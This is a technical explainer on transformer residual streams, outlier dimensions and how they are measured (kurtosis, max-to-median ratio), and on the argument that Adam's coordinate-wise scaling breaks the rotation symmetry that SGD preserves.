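# Adaptive optimizers as the source of a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream

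## Transformers, the residual stream and the Adam optimizer

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the lists, and the final lists are used to predict the next token. In trained transformers, a few positions in the list hold numbers far larger than the others, and these positions are the same whatever the text. This is odd because the network's equations give no obvious reason for one position to differ from another.

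The privileged basis may come from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Almost everyone trains transformers with Adam or a close variant of it, and Adam sets the step size separately for each weight. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested two other possible causes, normalization and floating-point rounding. They tentatively attributed the basis to Adam's per-weight scaling but said they had not shown this conclusively.

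### The residual stream

A transformer's residual stream is the vector of $d$ numbers, or coordinates, that it keeps for each token, with $d$ in the hundreds for small models and up to the tens of thousands for large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model initially looks up for that token) and everything that earlier layers have added.

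A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward block) works on each token alone. If $x$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $z$ the stream as it leaves, then

$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad z = y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(y)).$$

Norm is a rescaling step, and this order, with a normalization at the entrance of each block, is the Pre-Norm arrangement.

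Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, sort the weight matrices of such a layer into those that read from the stream and those that write to it. In attention, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ read by multiplying the normalized stream, which produces a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes to the first. The matrix $W_O$ then writes by turning the result back into $d$ numbers, which the block adds to the stream. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, the MLP reads through $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and writes through $W_{\text{down}}$.

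The MLP reads from the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of its own inner vector, and then writes back to the stream. Because the function acts on the entries one at a time, it singles out the axes of the inner vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, contrasts this with the residual stream, where no operation singles out the axes.

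Normalization comes close to being an exception. Its purpose is to keep the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which is common in recent models, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}} + b_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}.$$

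Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates, $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_i$ and $b_i$ are learned parameters. The divisor is the same for every coordinate, but each coordinate usually has its own normalization gain $\gamma_i$. Because the gain can scale each coordinate of the stream differently, it was an early suspected cause of the privileged basis.

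The original transformer and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, use Post-Norm, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. A Pre-Norm model normalizes only the copy that enters each block, without changing the stream itself. A coordinate that has grown large therefore stays large until a later block subtracts from it, which in the models of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mostly happens near the end of the network.

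### Axes and rotations

The size of a vector's coordinates depends on the axes as well as the vector. An arrow drawn on graph paper from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up has coordinates (3, 4) and length 5. If we keep the arrow fixed and turn the grid until its horizontal axis runs along the arrow, the coordinates become (5, 0). The arrow's length, which was spread over two coordinates of similar size, is now all in the first.

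A set of axes like this is a basis, and the change from one set of perpendicular axes to another is a rotation. In $d$ dimensions a rotation multiplies each vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one for which $R^\top R = I$. Lengths and angles stay as they were. (Strictly, orthogonal matrices include mirror reflections too, but nothing here turns on the difference.)

When $d$ is large, a vector in a random direction spreads its length over all the coordinates, and each is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length, or $1/64$ for $d = 4096$. One coordinate can dominate only if the vector lies almost exactly along an axis, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary.

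### SGD and Adam

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how poor the model's predictions are. At step $t$ the optimizer takes a small random batch of text and computes the gradient $g_t$, which holds, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little way against its gradient. With $\theta$ for the list of all weights and $\alpha$ for the learning rate,

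$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t.$$

One batch gives a noisy gradient, so people usually add momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients in which $\rho$ is often 0.9:

$$m_t = \rho\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, m_t.$$

Either way the same multiplier $\alpha$ applies to every weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave up that common multiplier. Their algorithm keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (the first moment, $m_t$) and one of its square (the second moment, $v_t$):

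$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Adam computes every square, root and division entry by entry. Kingma and Ba's default settings are a learning rate of 0.001, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, and decay rates of 0.9 for the first moment ($\beta_1$) and 0.999 for the second ($\beta_2$).

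The middle line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step with gradient $g$, $m$ is $0.1g$ and $v$ is $0.001g^2$. Dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2$ restores them to $g$ and $g^2$. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times too long, because $\sqrt{v}$ starts further below its proper size than $m$ does.

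The last line matters most here. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about 0.001 at every step. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying the gradients by a constant has no effect on the step, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. The step does shrink if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, because $\hat m$ then averages out towards zero and $\hat v$ does not. The longest steps go to weights whose gradient is nearly always zero. With the default settings, the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros can produce a step of roughly $3.2\alpha$.

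Epsilon limits this equalizing. It has almost no effect on a weight with ordinary gradients, but a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves only half as far as it would without epsilon, and one with a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ moves about a hundredth as far.

Most training runs also pull the weights towards zero, which people call weight decay. The simplest way is to add $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, but under Adam that pull then goes through the division as well and comes out weaker for weights with large gradients. AdamW, now the usual version, decouples the two:

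$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right),$$

so that every weight shrinks by the same fraction, $\alpha\lambda$, at each step.

Experiments on this subject also use two relatives of Adam, RMSProp and AdaFactor. RMSProp, which predates Adam, divides the raw gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, without Adam's first moment or bias correction. AdaFactor saves memory by storing only row and column averages of a weight matrix's squared gradients, from which it rebuilds an estimate for each entry. All three methods scale each weight's update separately, and what counts as a single weight depends on the axes used to write the matrix.

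### A few very large coordinates

Researchers studying BERT and related models first reported outlier dimensions, which are coordinates far larger in magnitude than the others whatever the input. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran sentences from film reviews and the question site Quora through BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. The smallest number was at coordinate 557 in 96.60% of the vectors. In RoBERTa-base, a similar model, the largest number was at coordinate 588 in every vector.

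They blamed the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode where in the text a token stands, because a RoBERTa that they trained without them had no outliers. But that model hardly worked. Its perplexity (the usual error measure for language models, where lower is better) was 354, against 4.3 for the version with positional embeddings, so its lack of outliers is weak evidence about models that do work. A footnote in the same paper may be more informative. It reports that different random initializations gave different outlier coordinates. Similarly, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, noticed that two public copies of BERT-base with the same configuration had outliers in different places. Chance therefore seems to determine which coordinates have outliers, whatever causes the outliers themselves.

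Kovaleva and colleagues also showed that RoBERTa relies heavily on its two outlier dimensions. Setting their normalization gain and bias to zero in every layer, 48 numbers in all, raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Doing the same to two randomly chosen dimensions gave an average loss of 2.00.

The inquiry into the optimizer goes back to a paper on running large models in less memory. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that some coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than those in the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a single text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers (values of 6 or more in absolute size), all in 6 coordinates. The outliers appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. Setting such coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing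 the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

The share of layers affected by outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but it grew smoothly when plotted against perplexity instead of model size. Small models also had some outliers, so researchers can study the cause in more affordable models.

Newer models still have extreme coordinates. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found 5 to 10 in each of three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, with values as high as 3,920. The models had between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters. Extremes of this kind are called massive activations and typically occur at only a few tokens, such as the first. Researchers do not always distinguish them from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues described, which are large across most of the text.

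Outliers matter to engineers because they increase rounding error when numbers are stored in 8 bits to save memory. The common method converts a set of values to whole numbers from −127 to 127 by dividing 127 by the largest absolute value in the set, multiplying every value by the result and rounding. Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary coordinates mostly lie between −3.5 and 3.5, so without outliers they would use the whole range. A single value of 60, about the size of the outliers in their largest model, reduces the multiplier to about 2.1. The ordinary values are then rounded to the fifteen whole numbers from −7 to 7, and any value with magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero. Giving each token its own multiplier does not help much, since nearly every token has the outlier.

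This kind of rounding raised the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which is worse than the 14.59 of the 6.7-billion-parameter model rounded the same way. *LLM.int8()* kept the handful of outlier dimensions in 16 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45. Rounding can also harm small models. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) saw perplexity rise from 16.00 to 63.4 in a Pre-Norm transformer with only 125 million parameters, which they had trained with Adam.

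The outliers are a nuisance for people who try to interpret models because they distort comparisons between representations. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. It is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so one very large coordinate can dominate it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random words in two late layers of the language model XLNet. In the last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the rest averaged about −0.08.

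The outliers also conflict with how interpretability researchers usually picture the stream. In that picture, a concept corresponds to a direction, which can point anywhere because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, wouldn't change what the model does. A strong feature should then look like a random vector in many dimensions, with a little of its length in every coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues took up the results of *LLM.int8()* and asked what the large coordinates represent. They also asked why the large values line up with coordinates at all, when no coordinate is special in the model's equations.

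## What "no privileged basis" means and how a departure is measured

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a symmetry in the transformer's equations. You can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour if you also rotate every matrix that touches it. The puzzle that Elhage and colleagues raised in 2023 depends on this symmetry.

### The rotation symmetry

Write the stream at one token as a column of $d$ numbers, $x$, and let $R$ be any rotation. Now store $Rx$ in place of $x$. The query matrix used to compute $W_Q x$, and it still gives that result if $W_Q R^\top$ takes its place:

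$$(W_Q R^\top)(R x) = W_Q\,(R^\top R)\,x = W_Q x.$$

A write needs the opposite correction. If an attention block used to add $W_O h$ to the stream, where $h$ is the block's inner vector, it now has to add $R W_O h$:

$$R x + (R W_O)\,h = R\,(x + W_O h).$$

The result is the rotated version of the original stream, so the next read works in the same way.

For example, the arrow (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) on the turned grid. A read with weights (2, 1) gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. On the turned grid the weights become (2, −1), and the read still gives 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. If a block then adds (1, 2), the stream moves to (4, 6). On the turned grid the block adds (2.2, 0.4) and the stream moves to (7.2, 0.4), which is the same arrow as (4, 6).

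Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this for the whole network in *SliceGPT*. The embeddings and the biases that a block adds to the stream rotate like any other write. The output matrix, which turns the final stream into predictions, rotates like a read. Every layer adds to the same stream, so the same $R$ has to apply from the embedding to the output. According to Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, using a different rotation in each layer requires an extra matrix on the path between layers. The weights also have to be free to change. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) freezes the output matrix so that rotating the stream does make a difference.

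Engineers rely on this symmetry to compress large models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream of Llama-2 70B so that the directions with the least activity fell on separate coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the model's performance on zero-shot tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers before storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits.

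### What normalization does to the symmetry

Normalization stands between the stream and each read. The algebra above therefore works only if normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized one. RMSNorm passes this test if all coordinates share a single gain $\gamma$, because the divisor depends only on the vector's length and a rotation keeps lengths:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx) = \gamma\,\frac{Rx}{\lVert Rx\rVert/\sqrt d} = R\left(\gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d}\right) = R\;\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

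*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact to carry a rotation through an entire transformer block.

Without normalization, any invertible matrix $S$ could take the place of $R$, with $S$ in the writes and $S^{-1}$ in the reads. One could multiply coordinate 7 by a hundred and divide every weight that reads it by a hundred, so the relative sizes of coordinates would be a matter of convention. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a model's weights an outsider can recover, notes that normalization does not generally commute with such an $S$, and uses orthogonal matrices instead. Comparing the sizes of coordinates is meaningful only because, with normalization, stretching a single coordinate generally changes what the model computes.

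Gains that differ between coordinates break the symmetry. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2. They turn (3, 4) into (3, 8). On the turned grid they leave (5, 0) as it is, and turning the grid back gives (3, 4) instead of (3, 8). (The divisor is the same in both cases, so the example leaves it out.)

The mean subtraction in LayerNorm also breaks rotational symmetry. The arrow (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The same arrow written in a rotated basis as (5, 0) has mean 2.5 and becomes (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. This break is milder because subtracting the mean removes only the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction with an equal share in every coordinate. Rotations that leave this direction in place still commute with the subtraction, and the subtraction treats all coordinates alike, so it could not make coordinate 7 differ from coordinate 8.

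Ashkboos and colleagues move both operations into neighbouring matrices, multiplying the gains into those that read the normalized stream and the mean subtraction into those that write to it. A LayerNorm transformer therefore computes the same function as some RMSNorm transformer without gains, which has the full symmetry. This equivalence applies to a finished model but not to training, where the optimizer adjusts the gains as separate parameters, one per coordinate. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to train a model with a single gain before they could rule out the gains as the cause.

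### Three claims under one phrase

Researchers use "no privileged basis" for three different claims. The first is that the architecture's equations treat all sets of perpendicular axes alike. The second is that, after training, the model's activations have the same statistics along its coordinate axes as along random axes. The third is that single coordinates carry no meaning, so looking for one that tracks plural nouns would be pointless.

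*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged if something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, as the MLP's nonlinear function does for its inner vector. It lists the residual stream as having no privileged basis. Six months later, Elhage and colleagues called the stream's basis privileged because of the activations they had measured. The two statements are compatible because the symmetry makes all rotated copies of a model equally good, but does not make training equally likely to arrive at each of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that features often fail to line up with the axes even where the architecture favours alignment.

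Activations can have no statistically preferred axes even when every coordinate has a clear meaning. If $d$ independent features are normally distributed with the same variance, and each is stored on its own coordinate, the activations form a round cloud, and no statistic of the cloud can distinguish those coordinates from any other axes. Yet coordinate 7 might encode only how formal the text is, which one could discover only by comparing the activations with the text.

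Conversely, a coordinate that stays at 30 for every input departs sharply from the expected statistics but carries no information about the text. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspect that outlier dimensions are like this, because the same ones are large for every input.

The claim about meaning needs a baseline, because even a random direction mixes many features and correlates a little with each. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a model's coordinates with randomly rotated axes. They distinguish whether the same axes recur in separately trained models from whether axes match features that people can name. To test recurrence, they match each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another and measure the correlation on fresh sentences. The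 correlation averaged 0.27 for the actual coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher for the actual coordinates in all 12 pairs of models.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares nine independently trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m and finds that the rotation that best maps one copy's stream onto another's looks uniformly random. The rotation's distance from the identity matrix is within 0.1% of $\sqrt{2d}$, the value for a random rotation. But this measure is too coarse to rule out a few shared axes. The squared distance is $2d$ minus twice the sum of the rotation's diagonal entries, so with Pythia-70m's 512 coordinates, one perfectly shared coordinate would change the distance by only about 0.1%. Even if two copies shared all their axes but in a different order, the distance would hardly differ from $\sqrt{2d}$, because a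 random shuffle leaves only about one coordinate in place. The paper's other test, which compares the rotation's eigenvalues with those of random rotations, has the same weakness because the eigenvalues of a large random shuffle also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

To recognize preferred axes, one has to know what a stream without them would look like. Take any activation vector $x$ and rotate it at random. The result is as long as $x$ and equally likely to point in any direction. The usual way to draw such a direction is to draw $d$ independent numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form. This works because their joint density,

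$$(2\pi)^{-d/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(g_1^2+\dots+g_d^2)\right),$$

depends only on that length, so no direction is likelier than another. Most other distributions would not do. For example, independent uniform numbers fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners.

When $d$ is large, the length of $g$ is very close to $\sqrt d$, so each coordinate of the rotated vector is about $\lVert x\rVert\, g_i/\sqrt d$. The $d$ coordinates of a single token then look like $d$ draws from one normal distribution.

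Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering the features. If every feature has a random direction, each adds normally distributed amounts to the coordinates, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal. The feature strengths can follow any distribution, because the values are normally distributed across the coordinates of one token, not across tokens.

They chose kurtosis to test for this shape. For one token whose coordinates have mean $\mu$,

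$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Multiplying every coordinate by the same nonzero number does not change the kurtosis. A normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ has a fourth moment of $3\sigma^4$, so its kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis of a sample of 1,000 normal values typically differs from 3 by about 0.15, so even a value of 4 would need an explanation other than chance.

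Suppose that $d = 1000$, one coordinate equals 30, and the other 999 are standard normal. The mean is close to zero and hardly matters. The average square is about (900 + 999)/1000 ≈ 1.9, and the average fourth power is about (810,000 + 3 × 999)/1000 ≈ 813, so

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) \approx \frac{813}{1.9^2} \approx 225.$$

A random rotation spreads the 30 over all the coordinates, with a typical size of $30/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.95$ in each. Combined with the ordinary values, this gives each coordinate a variance of about 1.9. The vector keeps its length, but its largest coordinate is now about 4.7 and its kurtosis is back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues ran the same check on a real model's activations, and a random rotation brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3.

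As the outlier grows, the kurtosis approaches a limit of about $d-2$. In the example, an outlier of 300 gives 976 and an outlier of 3,000 gives 998. Kaul and colleagues get about $d-4$ from the same model with an outlier as large as the width $d$. Wider models can therefore have higher kurtosis without having relatively larger outliers. In the GPT-2-style models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, the average kurtosis at the first token was 314 at a width of 512 and 1,657 at a width of 2,048. These are 62% and 81% of the limit, so the greater width accounts for most of the fivefold rise.

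### The measures in use

The simplest measure is a count of values above a threshold, such as the 6 that Dettmers and colleagues used. But any fixed threshold is arbitrary in a Pre-Norm model, because normalization divides out the scale of the stream. Kurtosis does not depend on scale. Elhage and colleagues compute it for each token and average over many tokens. Caples and Neuhaus, in a LessWrong post, subtract 3 to get the excess kurtosis, so that a stream without preferred axes scores about 0. In their 12-million-parameter model, excess kurtosis rose above 100 during training with Adam.

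He and colleagues use a different kurtosis. They first compute a root-mean-square value for each coordinate over $n$ tokens, and then the kurtosis of those $d$ values without subtracting their mean:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n X_{\alpha,j}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2},$$

where $X_{\alpha,j}$ is coordinate $j$ at token $\alpha$. The measure runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to $d$, when a single one dominates. Its value for a stream without preferred axes depends on the number of tokens. If the activations are independent and normal, it is $1 + 2/n$ on average, which is 3 for one token and close to 1 for a long text.

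Another reported measure is the max-to-median ratio, which is a token's largest absolute coordinate divided by its median absolute coordinate, usually averaged over tokens. It is at least 1 and has no upper limit. For 1,000 values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, it is about 5.

These measures can rank the same activations differently. With 1,000 coordinates, a long text and standard normal values everywhere else, they come out roughly as follows:

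| Departure | Kurtosis per token | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis of root-mean-square values | Max-to-median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| One coordinate at 30, every token | 225 | 222 | 225 | 44 |
| One coordinate at 30, one token in 100 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| One coordinate at 3,000, one token in 100 | 13 | 10 | 978 | 50 |

A coordinate at 30 in every token resembles an outlier dimension, and a coordinate at 3,000 in one token out of 100 resembles a massive activation. The outlier dimension is a much larger departure when measured by per-token kurtosis (225 against 13). The massive activation is larger when measured by the kurtosis of root-mean-square values (978 against 225), because the squares of a few very large values dominate the average over tokens. The two have similar max-to-median ratios.

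A stream can also have high per-token kurtosis without any outlier dimensions. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates holds one feature, and only ten features, a different ten each time, are active at any token. The per-token kurtosis is then about 250, but the kurtosis of the coordinates' root-mean-square values is about 1, because every coordinate is equally active over a long text. Per-token kurtosis responds both to coordinates that are always large and to sparse features that line up with coordinates, so it cannot be used alone to tell which is present.

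Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare because they cover different layers and tokens. Kaul and colleagues average over all layers and treat the first token separately. In their largest Adam-trained model, the first token had a kurtosis of 1,657 and the others 352. He and colleagues plot individual layers, and in their runs kurtosis could fall again later in training, so the result also depends on when they measured it. Caples and Neuhaus illustrate their measure with the middle layer's activations at the last token of a six-word sentence. The choice of measure may matter less within one set of models, as He and colleagues found that their two measures were highly correlated.

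A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that no axes are preferred. The round cloud of normally distributed features has a kurtosis of 3 even though each coordinate is a feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote but consider it unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. Kurtosis is also insensitive to moderate differences. If half the coordinates had twice the variance of the other half, the axes would matter, yet the kurtosis would be only 3.33. An experiment that brings kurtosis down to 3 shows that the outliers are gone, but some features could still line up with coordinates.

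### The argument that the optimizer is responsible

The case against Adam has five premises.

1. The architecture is symmetric. Rotating the stream and all the matrices that touch it leaves the model's function unchanged, and therefore its loss.
2. Trained transformers break the symmetry. Their largest values lie along single coordinates, and their kurtosis is far above 3 until someone rotates the activations.
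3. Plain gradient descent would not break it. A run that starts from rotated weights stays a rotated copy of the original run at every step.
4. Adam can break it, because it squares and divides gradients entry by entry.
5. Changing Adam removes the effect. The large coordinates disappear under an optimizer that respects rotations, or when Adam works in other coordinates than those in which the model stores its weights.

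The symmetry of the architecture follows from algebra, with the reservations about normalization, while the evidence for large coordinates in trained models comes from measurement. The premise about gradient descent is also mathematical, but it requires initial weights that favour no axes, such as independent normal values with equal variance. Gradient descent could still make some direction in the stream very large, but nothing would tie that direction to a coordinate, and it would almost certainly be spread over all of them. Gradient descent also does not work against coordinates that are already special. A commenter on Caples and Neuhaus's post describes SGD as agnostic about directions and guesses that a privileged basis would persist if training started with Adam and then switched to SGD.

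Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam works the same way if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. Adam therefore has no preference for one coordinate over another. If Adam causes the privileged basis, chance in the initial weights or the data must determine which coordinates grow, which fits the finding that outliers appear in different places when the initialization changes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) observed in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, so the choice of coordinates does matter in practice.

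Adam can break the symmetry, but that does not mean that it produces coordinates twenty times larger than the rest. Other parts of training also depend on the coordinates, including the separate gains and the rounding of floating-point numbers. The evidence that Adam causes the outliers must therefore come mostly from experiments that change the optimizer. These are hard to control, because a different optimizer also changes how fast a model learns and how good it becomes. A poorly trained model might lack outliers because it has learned little, as may be true of the RoBERTa without positional embeddings. A model trained with a different optimizer that lacks outliers is evidence that Adam causes them only if it predicts text about as well as the model that has them.

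## Which optimizers depend on the choice of coordinates

The architecture is symmetric, so every rotated copy of a transformer has the same loss. Whether training changes those copies in equivalent ways depends on the optimizer. For most optimizers, we can determine this with a little algebra, without training a model.

### Rotation equivariance

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights and the loss together rotates the whole training run. More precisely, if one run starts from weights $\theta_0$ and passes through $\theta_1, \theta_2$ and so on, a second run on the same batches starts from $R\theta_0$, with the loss rotated so that the new loss at $R\theta$ equals the old loss at $\theta$. The second run's weights $\tilde\theta_t$ must equal $R\theta_t$ at every step, for every rotation $R$, starting point and loss. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits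 ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, and Zhang and colleagues both use this definition and prove that SGD satisfies it.

The rotated loss is $\tilde L(\tilde\theta) = L(R^\top\tilde\theta)$, and by the chain rule its gradient is $R\,\nabla L(R^\top\tilde\theta)$. Suppose the two runs still match after step $t-1$. Then the second run's gradient is $\tilde g_t = R g_t$, and

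$$\tilde\theta_t = R\theta_{t-1} - \alpha R g_t = R(\theta_{t-1} - \alpha g_t) = R\theta_t.$$

The runs match at the start, so they match at every step. Momentum changes little, because

$$\tilde m_t = \rho R m_{t-1} + R g_t = R m_t,$$

and the step again comes out rotated. The same goes for any fixed weighted sum of past gradients, since rotating a sum is the same as adding up the rotated terms. Decoupled weight decay is harmless too: it multiplies all weights by one number, which commutes with a rotation.

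A rotation of the residual stream is a special case of an orthogonal transformation of all the weights. It rotates each row of the matrices that read from the stream and each column of the matrices that write to it, which preserves the sum of the squared weights. The architecture is symmetric under this rotation, so the loss doesn't change. Two SGD runs that start from rotated copies of a model therefore compute the same function at every step of training.

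### Where the proof fails for Adam

Adam's first moment is a weighted sum of gradients, so it rotates with them. Its second moment does not, because squaring entry by entry does not commute with rotation. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$(Rg)\odot(Rg) \neq R\,(g\odot g)$$

for most rotations.

Suppose a model has two weights and their gradient is (3, 1), so the squares of its coordinates are (9, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's coordinates to (2.83, −1.41), whose squares are (8, 2). Applying the same rotation to the old squares gives (7.07, −5.66), which cannot be a list of squares because one entry is negative.

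On the first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value, so only the signs remain. Ignoring the learning rate and the overall minus sign, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). In the turned axes, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), so Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The choice of axes alone changes the direction of Adam's step by 45 degrees. SGD steps along the gradient itself, so its direction is the same in both sets of axes.

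Ling, Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization*, encountered Adam's dependence on coordinates when using it to adjust three-dimensional shapes. Each point's first step went along a diagonal of the coordinate system, and a smoothing procedure that should have shrunk a circle evenly turned it into a diamond. The dependence persists in high dimensions. If a large model's gradient has normally distributed entries, Adam's first steps in two randomly chosen sets of axes point about 50 degrees apart.

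The discrepancy also lasts beyond the first step. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) compares training runs in original and rotated axes after 15 steps on a small problem whose loss is unchanged by the rotation. With AdamW, the weights differed by up to 1.8 after the rotation was undone, about as large as the weights themselves. With a form of SGD, they differed by about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

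Ling and colleagues made Adam rotation-equivariant by keeping one second moment for each point, computed from the squared length of the point's gradient, which rotation does not change. In the example above, the mean square is 5 in both sets of axes, (9 + 1)/2 and (8 + 2)/2, so both steps go along (3, 1). Xie and colleagues prove that AdaSGD, which is Adam with a single second moment for all the weights, is also rotation-equivariant. So an optimizer can adapt its step size to past gradients and still be equivariant, as long as it does not give each coordinate its own step size.

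### Reordering and sign flips

If the coordinates are reordered or their signs flipped, Adam's update is reordered or flipped in the same way, because reordering the coordinates only reorders the squared gradients and squaring removes a flipped sign. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves from the first step alone that no other orthogonal change of axes has this property. In the simple case where epsilon is zero, a gradient along one axis produces a first step of length $\alpha$. If the new axes spread that gradient over $k$ coordinates, Adam moves by $\alpha$ in each of them, for a total length of $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. The two lengths are equal only if $k = 1$, so every old axis must lie along a new one.

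Singh checked this on twelve small problems that involved fitting a matrix to incomplete measurements. He either reordered the starting weights and flipped their signs, or fully rotated them. Both changes moved the weights by about 1.4 times their length. Reordering and flipping left Adam's fitted matrix the same to about 15 decimal places, but a full rotation changed it by a third of its size on average.

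Adam distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions but treats all the axes the same way. Swapping coordinates 7 and 8 in the initial weights produces the same training run with those two coordinates swapped throughout.

### A criterion for other update rules

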